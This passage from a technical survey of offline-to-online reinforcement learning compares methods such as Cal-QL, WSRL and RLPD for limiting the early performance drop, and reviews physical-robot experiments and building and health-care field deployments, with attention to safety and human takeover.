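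Performance fell further as the share of offline data in each training batch dropped from 25% to none. The Q-function's error on the agent's new experience stayed small in every case, but its error on the offline data grew. An engineer who monitored only the error on new experience would therefore have missed the problem.

### Putting the Q-values on a realistic scale

CQL agents can get worse even if they keep the offline data. In *Cal-QL*, Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) tested four offline algorithms on a simulated task in which a robot picks up and places an object. All four brought the agent to about half of the maximum score. Three then improved slowly during online learning. The CQL agent's score fell and took a long stretch of online learning to recover. The recovery coincided with a rise in the agent's Q-values to a realistic level.

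Performance drops here because CQL underestimates good actions as well as poor ones. Suppose the best known action is worth 10 and a poor one 6, but the pretrained Q-function estimates their values as 3 and 1. When the agent tries the poor action, real rewards raise its estimate to 6. That is now the highest estimate, so the policy switches to the poor action.

Cal-QL prevents this by stopping CQL's penalty from pushing a value below a reference policy's return. The designers choose this policy, usually the controller that produced the records, and look up the return it earned from each recorded state. In the loss above, max(Q, V) replaces Q in the first average, where V is that return. If the old controller earned 7 from this state, the best known action keeps a value of at least 7, and the poor action can't overtake it with a value of 6. An action worth 8 still could, but switching to it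 would improve on the old controller.

Nakamoto and colleagues call a Q-function calibrated if, in every recorded state, the average value it gives to the policy's actions is at least the reference policy's true value. Adding this condition to CQL takes one line of code, and the resulting method beat the best earlier methods on 9 of 11 benchmark tasks.

A neural network satisfies the condition only approximately, on average over the recorded states. The method also needs the full return that followed each recorded state, which is easy to add up only if episodes end. Zhou and colleagues had to go back to CQL for simulated running robots, whose records had no such ending. A heating system also runs without end, so its designers would have to estimate the floor. The floor applies to recorded states, so it gives little protection against the downward spiral, which begins in unfamiliar ones. This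 is consistent with the Cal-QL agent's decline on kitchen-partial.

### Training on the old records throughout

If losing the records causes the spiral, the agent can keep them, so that its Q-function goes on fitting the old data while it learns from the new. The agent then improves more slowly, because the records and the penalty both hold it near its old behaviour. *ANCHOR* (2026) found the same trade-off when it tested CQL on four tasks. Removing the old data could cause an early fall in performance, and keeping the penalty during online learning could lower the final success rate.

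Some researchers skip pretraining and train on the old records during online learning. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) introduces one such method, RLPD. The agent starts with random networks, and half of every training batch comes from the old records and half from its own experience. With this change alone, the Q-values sometimes grew without limit. Layer normalisation stopped that by capping the Q-value of any action, however unfamiliar, at the size of the weights in the network's last layer. RLPD also trains many Q-functions in parallel and makes several updates for each step in the environment. On standard benchmarks it did up to 2.5 times as well as earlier methods.

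An RLPD agent has no pretrained policy to unlearn, but its first actions are random, so it has a full cold start. Ball and colleagues also found that some common design choices help on one task and hurt on another, so they recommend testing several.

Even so, Zhou and colleagues found that RLPD agents, which started from scratch, learned substantially faster on three simulated tasks than pretrained Cal-QL agents that kept their pretraining data.

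### Collecting new data before learning

Zhou and colleagues wanted an agent that keeps its pretraining, learns as fast as RLPD and doesn't need the old dataset. Their method, called WSRL (for warm-start reinforcement learning), works as follows:

1. Pretrain a policy and a Q-function on the offline data, then put the data aside.
2. Let the pretrained policy act for 5,000 steps without changing it, and store what happens.
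3. Start ordinary online learning from that store, without any pessimism penalty. The agent has ten Q-functions with layer normalisation and makes four updates per step.

The 5,000 steps resemble the offline data, so the Q-values there aren't too pessimistic. They also come from the situations the agent will now face. Training on them makes the Q-values realistic before unfamiliar states can lower them.

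On seven tasks, WSRL learned faster and performed better at the end than other methods that discarded the offline data. It also beat RLPD and usually beat Cal-QL agents that kept the offline data. Filling the replay buffer with random actions hardly helped, and 5,000 steps from the offline dataset worked less well than 5,000 new ones. Collecting only 1,000 steps sometimes made learning unstable, and collecting 20,000 slowed improvement on one of three tasks.

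This phase, like the collection phase for residual agents, adds no risk while it lasts, but 5,000 steps take about seven months at one decision an hour.

Zhou and colleagues tested WSRL every 2,000 steps on six tasks and still saw performance dip soon after the collection phase, although WSRL recovered much faster than CQL or Cal-QL. They then kept the policy fixed for another 10,000 or 30,000 steps while only the Q-function learned, but performance still dipped as soon as they let the policy change.

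The WSRL paper argues that no method without the old data can avoid an early fall on every task. On the keypad with a 20-press code, an agent that knows the whole code scores 1, but changing a single press drops its score to 0, so even a slight change to the policy can cause a fall. As evidence that WSRL doesn't forget, the paper shows that its policy stayed close to the pretrained one in the states it now visits. The policy changed more in other recorded states, such as parts of a maze that don't lead to the current goal. That is harmless in a maze, but a hospital's old records may include rare emergencies, and if the policy changed how it handles them, the change would go unnoticed until the next emergency.

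### A penalty for leaving the pretrained policy

The repairs so far work through the Q-function or the data. Another option is to restrain the policy. Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *XQCfD*, pretrain a policy by copying expert demonstrations and keep a fixed copy of it. During online learning, the policy maximises

Q-value − α × (difference from the copy)

where the difference is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero at the start, because the policy and the copy are identical. The Q-function has to promise a large enough gain before the policy moves away.

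The method was tested with ten seeds on 11 simulated manipulation tasks, most with 200 demonstrations. Performance hardly fell when online learning began. On one set of tasks, comparison agents that started from the same kind of policy lost that policy's performance and needed 100,000 to a million steps to recover it. Without the penalty, the method's own agent completely lost its pretrained ability on 6 of the 11 tasks and didn't regain it, which is forgetting in the sense defined above. On the other five, the copied policy succeeded so rarely that the agent had little ability to lose.

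The benefit depends on the demonstrations. Where the copied policy succeeded in only 20% to 30% of attempts, performance still fell slightly, and the method was barely ahead of an agent that only had the demonstrations in its training data. A stronger penalty reduces the fall but also limits later improvement, and Palenicek and colleagues set its strength by hand. Their theoretical guarantee is that each update improves on the copied policy as judged by the Q-function, so actual performance can still be worse if the Q-function is wrong.

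The policy is also designed to act almost at random in states unlike the demonstrations, so that the penalty doesn't tie it to meaningless copied actions there. This helps exploration in simulation. On an aircraft or in intensive care, random actions in an unfamiliar state would be especially dangerous, and a designer would want the agent to hand control to a person or a backup controller instead.

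The copy has to stay fixed. Some algorithms include a term that keeps imitating the agent's stored data, which protects the old behaviour only while the old data are still there. In *Freeze, Don't Clone*, Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) showed that without those data, the agent starts to imitate its own recent actions, its behaviour becomes less varied, and the critic gets less useful data to learn from. Stopping the imitation and keeping the original copy substantially improved online learning for three algorithms on seven groups of simulated tasks.

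### A rule for choosing a repair

The repairs perform very differently from task to task. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that none is best everywhere and treats the algorithm as another setting to choose through online trials. In a critical domain, each trial could expose people to another drop in performance, so a rule for choosing the algorithm in advance would be much more valuable.

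Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, propose one. It starts from two numbers, the score of the pretrained policy and the average score of the episodes in the records. The higher of the two is the offline baseline. They then describe an online learning curve with two measures:

stability = lowest score − offline baseline (or 0 if the score never falls below the baseline)

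plasticity = highest score − lowest score

The best score an agent reaches is then the offline baseline plus stability plus plasticity. In the heating example, the old controller's logs average 70 and Agent B starts at 65, so the baseline is 70. B's lowest week is 60 and its best is 90, so its stability is −10 and its plasticity is 30. The sum is 70 − 10 + 30 = 90. Agent A, which started from nothing, has a stability of −60 and a plasticity of 80. Plasticity alone is a poor guide because an agent's plasticity can be high when its score first drops a long way.

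Their rule is that learning should stay close to the policy or the records, whichever is better. They tested it in 63 settings, pairing each of 21 combinations of task and dataset with three pretraining algorithms, and used ten seeds and 500,000 online steps for each setting. They counted a difference between the policy and the records only if it was clearly larger than 5 points out of 100.

| Pretrained policy compared with the records | What the rule recommends | Settings | Prediction right | Prediction reversed |
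|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly better | Stay near the policy: collect data with it first, or keep the offline algorithm's penalty | 32 | 24 | 2 |
| About equal | Either | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Clearly worse | Keep training on the records, possibly after resetting the networks | 23 | 19 | 1 |

The rule was right in 45 settings and picked the wrong winner in 3. In the other 15, it predicted a winner and the two kinds of repair tied, or it predicted a tie and one of them won. Always predicting that policy repair would win would have been right in 27 settings. The rule's number of correct predictions depends somewhat on the 5-point margin, rising to 46 with no margin and falling to 37 with a 10-point margin.

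Two examples show when each case arises. In one dataset for a simulated hopping robot, the records mix good and bad attempts and average 15 points, but the pretrained policy scores 100. Offline learning has picked out the good parts, and little more can be learned from the records. In a task where a simulated hand moves a ball, all 36 recorded attempts succeed, but the policy trained on them succeeds 1% of the time, so nearly all the useful knowledge is still in the records. The pretraining algorithm matters too. On kitchen-partial, the records average 59 points, a Cal-QL policy scores 76 and a policy that copies the records scores 22, so the two policies need opposite repairs even though they were trained on the same dataset.

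To apply the rule, an engineer has to know how well the pretrained policy performs. This is easy to measure in a simulator, but on a real system someone has to run the policy or estimate its score from the records. The rule also predicts the score at the end of training, in most cases over the last 50,000 of the 500,000 steps, and a system making one decision an hour would take 51 years to reach that period.

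Li and colleagues also report the early drops in performance, which suggest a different choice. The table gives averages for the 32 settings where the policy clearly outperformed the recorded data, on a scale where 100 is about expert level.

| Repair | Furthest below the baseline in the first 50,000 steps | Best gain over the baseline in 50,000 steps | Best gain in 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
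| None | 35 | 17 | 43 |
| Collect 5,000 steps first | 33 | 17 | 47 |
| Keep the offline penalty | 16 | 13 | 32 |
| Keep the records | 29 | 16 | 42 |
| Keep the records, reset the networks | 62 | −3 | 40 |
| Keep the penalty and the records | 7 | 13 | 27 |

Collecting data first gives the best final result but hardly reduces the fall. Keeping both the penalty and the records reduces the fall by four-fifths, with only 4 points less improvement over the first 50,000 steps. For a hospital or a power plant, that seems the better choice, even though the rule would not select it. The fall after collecting data first had a standard deviation of 35 points, so performance hardly dropped in some settings and collapsed in others.

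The same measure is harder to interpret for policies that start out worse than the records. The policy that moves the ball 1% of the time is 99 points below its baseline before online learning begins, so a very low stability doesn't mean that performance fell.

### Whether to pretrain the Q-function at all

Because pessimistic values cause so much trouble, a pretrained Q-function may not be worth keeping. Discarding it seems reckless given the maze experiment, but an agent can partly train a new one before online learning begins.

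Zhou and colleagues tested the pretrained policy and the pretrained Q-function separately. Starting from the policy was crucial for fast learning. Starting from the Q-function helped in the mazes but made no difference in some other tasks. Their explanation is that the maze records cover almost every location, while those for the kitchen and the simulated hand are much narrower, so pretraining on them produces a worse Q-function.

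*Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (Dong, Polonsky and colleagues, July 2026) compared two agents on six robot manipulation tasks. Both had the same copied policy and expert data, but only one had a pretrained Q-function. Pretraining the Q-function brought little or no gain, and on several tasks the agent without it learned better.

They attribute this to the Q-function having been trained on the records, so that it estimates the return from an action if the agent continues with its pretrained policy. Online learning needs the return if the agent continues with the improved policy, which doesn't exist yet. To test this explanation, they trained a policy to nearly 100% success, so that it had almost nothing left to learn, and compared its Q-function with that of an agent that had finished online learning. The two ranked actions similarly but not identically.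 Three attempts to correct the pretrained Q-function offline, by searching for better actions in advance, made no difference.

Dong and colleagues propose using the offline data differently. They train several policies to imitate it, let each one act for a while and train the Q-function on the combined experience. Because the policies differ slightly, this experience includes more than one action in similar states, so the Q-function can learn which is better. Performance was on average 1.26 times that of an agent with an ordinary pretrained Q-function. On a real system, an operator would have to let several imperfect policies take control, including any that turned out to be bad.

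*Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) drops the pretrained critic. The agent learns to copy the recorded behaviour, then trains a new critic on the old records for about 0.5% of all training steps. The paper tests this with four algorithms on eight groups of manipulation tasks, using five seeds each. Dropping the pretrained critic gave clearly better results on some of the harder tasks, including a set of puzzles where one algorithm's success rate rose from less than 40% to about 70%. It made little difference on most of the easier tasks.

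They attribute the drop in performance to the quality of the offline data. Most of the attempts in these datasets fail, so a critic trained on them for a long time assigns low values to every state. A new critic is inaccurate at first but adapts quickly. In a 4 × 4 grid world built to reproduce this problem, the new critic's values stayed closer to the true ones than the pretrained critic's did throughout online learning.

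Narrow data can't be the whole explanation, since a pretrained critic can also suffer from broad but poor data. The findings fit Li and Zhang's theorem that even a fairly accurate pretrained Q-function may not reduce the online data needed for further improvement. The teams agree that the pretrained policy is worth keeping, and all of them give the critic some data to adjust to at the start. The critic-free method uses only old records for this and needs no steps on the real system, while the other two need new experience.

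The dispute is partly about later performance, which matters less for a cold start. On some of the six tasks, pretraining the Q-function sped up learning slightly at the beginning, but Dong and colleagues discount this because the advantage later disappeared. A hospital might value a better first month more than an equal final score. Both 2026 studies mainly compare learning speed and final performance, and neither makes the depth of the early drop its main result.

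### How far performance falls, and for how long

The most direct measurements come from *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026). Its method, HiP3, pretrains a pool of policies, some cautious and some bold. It tries them out on the new task, keeps five and chooses among them at every step while they continue to learn. Two simulated robots, one that runs (HalfCheetah) and one that hops (Hopper), learned online for 100,000 steps. Some runs kept the same conditions as in the records, while others had stronger gravity, more friction, added noise and different rewards.

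The table gives the lowest score during online learning and the number of steps before the agent first returned to its starting level. A random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Each row covers three runs.

| Robot and records | Conditions | Average lowest score | Median steps to recover | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random | Same | 33 | 8,000 | 7,000–9,000 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | Same | 47 | 11,000 | 7,000–18,000 |
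| Hopper, random | Same | 15 | 24,000 | 15,000–31,000 |
| Hopper, mixed | Same | 43 | 18,000 | 12,000–28,000 |
| HalfCheetah, random | Changed | 27 | 7,000 | 6,000–10,000 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | Changed | 39 | 9,000 | 7,000–12,000 |
| Hopper, random | Changed | 11 | 26,000 | 13,000–38,000 |
| Hopper, mixed | Changed | 28 | 17,000 | 10,000–24,000 |

Performance fell by an average of about 8 points when conditions stayed the same and 13 when they changed. The median recovery across all 24 runs took 12,000 steps. Eighteen runs recovered within 20,000 steps and all 24 within 38,000, so the drop was unlearning rather than forgetting.

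Cal-QL fell by 3 points on average when the conditions stayed the same, but by 13 when they changed. Its floor comes from returns that the old controller earned under the old conditions, so the floor may be wrong under new ones. Real systems usually change between data collection and deployment, so the 13-point drop is probably more relevant.

How long such a recovery would take on a real system depends on how often the agent acts.

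| Real system | 12,000 steps | 38,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm acting ten times a second | 20 minutes | 63 minutes |
| Cooling plant adjusted every five minutes | 6 weeks | 19 weeks |
| Heating controller acting once an hour | 16 months | 4.3 years |
| Health app sending 100 users one message a day | 4 months | 12.5 months |

If the heating controller's score fell 13 points and recovered linearly over those 16 months, it would lose about as much reward as it would by using random boiler settings instead of expert ones for a month. The step counts come from one method on simulated running and hopping, so they don't predict how long a building's controller would take to recover. But they show why a dip that looks brief on a learning curve could last longer than a winter.

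These curves can also understate the problem. They show scores from separate test runs at intervals, so a drop that recovers before the next test doesn't appear. Li and colleagues, for example, tested only every 5,000 steps.

The November paper recommends caution in safety-critical settings and suggests keeping the pretrained policy as a fallback or delaying aggressive updates. A fallback limits the loss only if someone notices the drop in time. If daily scores vary around a known average with a standard deviation of 30 points, an operator would need about three weeks of scores to distinguish a 13-point drop from bad luck with reasonable confidence. Switching back also doesn't undo lasting effects.

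Unlike the conservative algorithms, none of the repairs here checks a changed policy against the old one before using it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy pretrained offline becomes a live control system once it starts to collect new data, and must then meet the same safety requirements as any other.

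## Experiments on physical robots

A mistake on a laboratory robot usually causes only minor damage or delay, such as a cracked leg, a spilled cup or ten lost minutes of a researcher's time. Robots also learn in real time and can't be reset by restarting a program. Researchers can therefore use them to check, with little risk, whether the remedies from simulated benchmarks work on real equipment.

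### What a machine adds to the experiment

The Gymnasium Ant is a simulated four-legged robot that researchers have used to test algorithms since 2015. Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Ant*, built a physical version that weighs 1.2 kg and costs about $2,200 in parts. Two algorithms learned to make it walk with no pretraining. Each had five 80-minute runs, and in every run the robot was walking competently within about an hour.

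This cold start took little time and few resources because the designers had prepared for it. They chose oversized motors and limited the joints' range so that the legs couldn't hit each other. The robot's task was to walk back and forth, so nobody had to carry it back to a starting point. For one algorithm, they also cut the initial random movement from 5,000 steps to 2,000, about four minutes, because random actions could damage the robot.

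The robot still wore out and had other physical problems, none of which occur in the simulated Ant unless someone programs them in. During development, holes formed in its feet, and its hip cover and leg housings cracked. In one run a leg broke, and the team needed up to ten minutes to repair it. Cables sometimes tangled around the legs, and someone had to pause the run to free them. In a stress test, a knee motor on a cheaper version of the robot overheated and shut down after half an hour. Walking also ground fine dust from the wooden floor, which changed the friction under the robot's feet.

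Even this learning "from scratch" relied on a simulator. To choose the settings for the simpler algorithm, Lupu and colleagues tried 100 combinations in simulation with ten random seeds each. At 80 minutes a run, the same search would have taken 56 days on the robot.

### Training in a simulator first

A designer can also move the whole cold start into a simulator and deploy the finished policy, but the simulator and the machine behave differently, a problem called the reality gap. Lupu and colleagues trained 2,304 policies in simulation, chose a sample with simulated speeds from 13 to 23 cm per second, and ran each on the robot for ten minutes without further learning. All of them walked in the right direction, but the policy that was best in simulation came sixth on the robot. Some earlier policies had exploited a simulator error that let the robot move forward by rapidly jittering its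 feet, which didn't work on the real robot. A simulator can therefore provide a much better start than random actions and still be a poor guide to which policy to deploy.

The standard way to narrow the gap between simulation and reality is domain randomisation. The designer trains one policy in thousands of copies of the simulator, each with slightly different friction, lighting or camera position, so that the policy can't depend on any one version being correct. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) compares policies for the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, trained in 128 copies and in 8,192. Both sets scored about the same in simulation, but on the real robot the policies trained in 128 copies were less stable and earned much less reward.

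If a gap remains, the policy can keep learning on the robot. As and colleagues used more than 100 training runs on three robots to study how to do this without losing what the policy learned in simulation. They mostly used an ordinary off-policy actor-critic algorithm.

| Robot | Task | Problem after simulation | Warm-up phase | Did the warm-up matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franka arm | Find a cube by camera and lift it | Reached the cube but often failed to grasp it | 20 episodes | No, learning succeeded without it |
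| Unitree Go1 | Follow joystick commands | Walked unsteadily | 5 episodes | Yes, it prevented a drop |
| Race car | Park at a target as fast as possible | Overshot the target | 5 episodes | Yes, it prevented a drop |

The warm-up phase, in which the pretrained policy acts without being updated, as in WSRL, takes little time on fast machines. The race car makes 60 decisions a second, so its five episodes took about 21 seconds of driving. The arm may not have needed the phase because a failed grasp leaves it in a familiar position, while a stumble or a skid soon leads to states that the simulator never produced. This is a guess, and with three seeds per setting, chance could also have played a part.

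The Go1's cold-start problem was partly deliberate, because As and colleagues limited the speeds it practised in simulation to leave it something to learn. A policy trained without this limit in 8,192 copies of the simulation walked well on the real robot with no further learning, so the best remedy for that robot was better simulation.

Keeping the simulator's data was an alternative to the warm-up. Half of each training batch initially came from simulation, and that share fell to zero over five episodes. This made learning faster and more stable without any extra steps on the machine. The simulated data eventually has to be removed because the simulator's physics is slightly wrong.

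The third measure was to change the policy more slowly. Without it, none of the three robots improved reliably, even after a warm-up. The critic learned its values under the simulator's physics, so it overestimates some actions on the real robot. This starts the same downward spiral as in the previous section, except that the values are too high instead of too low.

The remedy gives the critic time to catch up with the policy. Suppose that each critic update removes 10% of the remaining error. One update would leave 90% of the error, and 20 updates would leave 12%. In their experiments, As and colleagues changed the policy only once every 20 critic updates and made each change smaller. With these settings, the Franka arm reached a nearly perfect success rate after about ten minutes, including reset time.

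A trained model can sometimes replace a simulator when no good one exists. Qiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Achieve What You Imagined*, began with a large model that generates both a video of a task and the actions to carry it out. A second, fixed model predicted the result of those actions, and training rewarded actions whose predicted result matched the video and a picture of the goal. On four tasks with a real UR5 arm, average success rose from 43.4% to 75.1%. The robot made no attempts during this training, so nothing could break, but people had first recorded between 40 and 200 demonstrations per task. The final policy still failed in about a quarter of its attempts on the real arm.

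### Imitation followed by short real-world learning

Many handling tasks are hard to simulate because they involve cloth, liquid or slippery fruit. Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RL-100*, trained robots for such tasks in three stages:

1. A person operates the robot remotely, and a network learns to imitate the recordings.
2. The team trains a critic and a model of the environment on all the data so far, and uses them to improve the policy offline. An update goes through only if the predicted return rises by at least 5%. The improved policy then runs on the robot, the team adds the new attempts to the data, retrains the imitation network on all of it and repeats the cycle.
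3. The policy learns online for a few hours to remove the remaining failures.

The second stage also uses the real robot, but the policy stays fixed while the robot acts. The check before each update resembles safe policy improvement, although it relies on learned predictions and has no guaranteed error rate.

The table shows success rates after each stage, followed by the hours of data collection. The imitation column gives results for whichever of two imitation methods did better on average.

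| Task | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Demonstrations (h) | Stage 2 robot time (h) | Stage 3 robot time (h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into a slot | 64% | 90% | 100% | 2 | 8 | 7.5 |
| Bowling | 80% | 88% | 100% | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Pour nuts from a cup | 48% | 92% | 100% | 1 | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| Fold a towel | 68% | 94% | 100% | 5 | 11 | 8.5 |
| Unscrew a nut | 70% | 94% | 100% | 0.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
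| Place an orange on a juicer | 88% | 94% | 100% | 1.5 | 10.5 | 12.5 |
| Remove the squeezed orange | 76% | 86% | 100% | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Fold a box | 48% | 96% | 100% | 3 | 9.3 | 3 |
| Average | 68% | 92% | 100% | 1.9 | 6.8 | 5.3 |

Across the eight tasks, people spent 15.5 hours on demonstrations, and the robots then made about 7,800 attempts over 97 hours. Most of the improvement came in the second stage. The last 8 points took 43 hours of online learning. Lei and colleagues describe online learning as the most resource-intensive stage because of tuning, resets and approvals.

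A person was present throughout. On seven of the eight tasks, an operator pressed a key to record each success, and the operator could stop an attempt early for safety. People also had to reset the robots. Lei and colleagues name resets and recovery from failures as the main practical bottlenecks.

The final policies succeeded in all 1,000 test attempts across two versions of the policy. Most tasks had only 50 attempts per version, and a policy that fails 5% of the time would still succeed 50 times in a row about once in 13 tries. Even 1,000 successes in 1,000 attempts are consistent with a failure rate of 0.3%. At that rate, a robot serving 300 customers a day would fail almost daily. Performance fell when conditions changed. With stray objects in the workspace, the block-pushing policy succeeded 80% of the time. After one to three hours of extra training on a cup of a different shape, the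 pouring policy succeeded only 60% of the time.

The juicing robot also served passing customers in a shopping mall for about seven hours without a failure. This is good evidence that the trained policy was reliable outside the laboratory, but it isn't evidence about the cold start, because the policy was fixed during the mall test.

There is little information about the learning period. Lei and colleagues plot online learning for only one task, bowling, where the success rate rose from just over 80% to a steady 100% after about 190 attempts, with no initial drop. They don't report the number of failures on any task. In pouring, the robot made 741 attempts during the second stage. If its success rate stayed between the initial 48% and the final 92%, it failed roughly 60 to 385 times. That many failures is tolerable when a robot is pouring nuts, but would be disastrous if it were giving injections.

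### Human takeover during learning

An operator can also prevent failures by taking control. In HIL-SERL, the usual baseline in later studies, a person watches the robot learn and steers it with a 3D mouse when it is stuck or about to fail. The robot learns from these corrections as well as from its own experience. In a cold start, the takeovers stop some bad actions and show the agent a better one in the state where it needed help. *VLA-Precision* (2026) reports that HIL-SERL needs 1 to 2.5 hours to reach near-perfect success, compared with 12.1 hours of robot time per task for RL-100, but that HIL-SERL handles variations within a task poorly.

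Training with human intervention requires a person's constant attention. *UniIntervene* (2026) gives part of this supervision to software. On five tasks with a real UR7e arm, it raised average success by 8.6% compared with HIL-SERL and reduced human interventions by 57%. It measured interventions as the share of all steps that a person controlled, over three training runs. A share of 30%, for example, would fall to about 13%. This share measures labour more directly than safety, because it also falls if an operator steps in too late. A follow-up system, *UniIntervene++* (2026), trains the supervising software alongside the robot's policy but keeps human override as a separate safety layer.

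People's corrections are also less reliable than the method assumes. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with experience of remote operation supervised a robot learning three tasks in simulation, where the researchers could judge each action against a nearly optimal Q-function. The human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the person. The paper therefore recommends treating corrections as hints instead of instructions.

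*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) reports that the timing of interventions also strongly affected how well HIL-SERL and another method learned. The paper advises operators to complete the first three to five episodes for the robot, then let it explore on its own after a serious deviation, and step in early only if serious deviations keep recurring. It acknowledges that people can't follow this procedure strictly. The procedure is also hard to reconcile with a critical domain, where a supervisor must step in at the first serious deviation to protect the equipment, even when letting the robot continue might help it learn.

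Software can also take over before a failure. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, gave a Franka arm two added networks. One predicts whether the next few steps will lead to a failure that a person would have to fix, such as a ball rolling out of reach. If the predicted risk is too high, the other replaces the learner's action with one meant to recover. Both learn from recordings before online learning begins and then stay fixed. The recordings took 30 to 60 minutes per task and included failures that an operator caused on purpose.

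On three tasks with 50 training episodes each, this protection reduced failures by 73.1% compared with the same learner without it. The protected learner's final return was 25% higher on one task and within 4% of the unprotected learner's on the other two, so the protection didn't slow learning. But a poor takeover policy can increase failures. In *SafeExplorer*'s (2026) simulated walking experiments, recovery controllers below a certain quality led to about three times as many falls as ordinary learning without one.

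### Improving a large pretrained robot model

*Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) combines a large vision-language-action model with two small networks that learn online and make up for its slowness and imprecision. The large model proposes several short sequences of movements. By the time they are ready, the images it used are up to a sixth of a second old, so one small network adjusts each proposal to the latest images. The size of the adjustment is limited, as in residual learning. The other small network, a critic, then picks the best of the original and adjusted proposals.

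All four tasks involved moving objects. No method had more than ten minutes of online robot data per task. The table gives the number of successes in 30 test attempts.

| Task | Imitation | Imitation that allows for the delay | RLPD | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick a block off a rotating plate | 19 | 22 | 0 | 30 |
| Balance a ball on a plate | 8 | 12 | 12 | 28 |
| Take an object from another arm | 10 | 22 | 0 | 30 |
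| Kick a ball past a moving defender | 13 | 16 | 6 | 28 |
| Average success rate | 42% | 60% | 15% | 97% |

Dong and colleagues report an improvement from 42% to 97%. Their online learning started from a model that already allowed for the delay, so about 37 of those 55 points come from the learning itself. RLPD, which starts with random networks, is the cold-start comparison over the same ten minutes.

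No one took control during training, although a person reset some of the tasks. The team began online learning once imitation alone succeeded about 30% of the time. That is a reasonable starting point for catching a ping-pong ball on a plate, but an operator of critical equipment would need a policy that performs nearly as well as the existing controller before starting online learning.

*Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) raised success rates on three harder two-arm tasks from 36%, 44% and 12% to 92%, 88% and 38%. Online learning on a real robot can make a good pretrained policy dependable, but it doesn't reliably fix a bad one.

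### Which studies count failures

The studies of online learning above differ widely in what they measured while the robot was learning.

| Study | Evidence about the learning period | Does it count failures? |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Failures that would need a person to fix | Yes |
| Lupu and colleagues | Reward over time, with manual stops and a breakage marked | Partly |
| *UniIntervene* | Share of steps under human control | No, only the help given |
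| As and colleagues | Reward in every episode | No, falls and collisions don't appear |
| Dong and colleagues | Success rate during training | Only as unsuccessful attempts |
| Lei and colleagues | Success rate during training on one task of eight | No |

A reward curve can show a drop in performance, but it scores a robot that stands still and one that falls off a table as similar failures. A failed attempt can be anything from a harmless miss to a broken gripper. In the block-pushing task of Lei and colleagues, pushing the block into the slot the wrong way round can break the tool on the robot's arm, but the success rate counts this the same as any other failure.

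Even in the study that counts failures directly, the failures were mild. Li and colleagues treated an ordinary object as fragile and recorded a failure whenever it hit the wall. In another task, the moving obstacle was a decorative flower. They counted the steps spent in a failed state, not separate accidents. Each task had 50 training episodes, so an accident that happens once in 1,000 episodes would probably never have occurred.

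The robot experiments did not involve bystanders. *SafeExplorer* counts falls during training, but only in simulation, and it ruled out any experiment that could affect people nearby. It also states that its method does not replace human supervision or emergency stops. These precautions are sensible in a laboratory, but they mean that the robot experiments provide almost no data on harm to people, which is the main concern in a hospital or an occupied building.

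## Field deployments in buildings and health care

In an occupied building or a health app, people are part of the system the agent controls, so they live with its poor decisions while it learns. In these settings, researchers have mostly tried agents whose actions can do limited harm, such as changing a thermostat setting or sending a phone reminder.

### Few learning controllers reach a real building

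A heating or cooling controller that learns from scratch has to train for far longer than tenants would tolerate. *One for Many* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) cites controllers that needed 50 to 100 months of data and more complex ones that needed over 4,000 months, or more than 330 years. Engineers can train the agent in a simulator instead, but that requires a detailed model of each building, which learning was supposed to make unnecessary.

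*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, November 2026) reports that 11% of studies reached a real building. The figure comes from an older count by Wang and Hong, so the share may have changed. For homes, *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reports only four earlier peer-reviewed field tests, which ran for 43 days in total.

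| Year | Place | Days of testing | Where the agent learned first | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Test room in Leuven, Belgium | 3 | In the room itself, for 15 days | Cooling coincided with solar power production |
| 2020 | Detached house in Knoxville, US | 5 | Simulator | Costs 11–21% below a simulated baseline |
| 2022 | Unit in a demonstration building in Dübendorf, Switzerland | 5 | Simulator | 27% less energy |
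| 2025 | Unit in a demonstration building in Dübendorf | 30 | Simulator | 26–32% less energy |

Only the Leuven agent went through its whole cold start in a real building, and it did so in a test room.

A building with an existing controller usually has records that an agent can learn to imitate before it takes over. Hagström, Garg and Oliveira (2024), in *Employing Federated Learning for Training Autonomous HVAC Systems*, describe a 2020 test of this approach by Chen and colleagues. That team trained a policy to copy the existing controller, then used it to control a real conference room while it continued to learn. The policy performed reasonably well from the start and reduced cooling demand. However, a conference room is an easier place to learn than a home, because people who find it too warm can leave.

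Xu and colleagues tried to reduce the data needed from a new building. Their controller has two parts. One calculates how much each room's temperature should change, and engineers can copy it from another building. The other converts that change into airflow settings for the new building, and needs only about two weeks of records from a simple on-off controller. A new building without records could run the on-off controller for two weeks, which would keep the rooms comfortable but use more energy. They tested their controller only in simulated buildings.

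### A month in an occupied house

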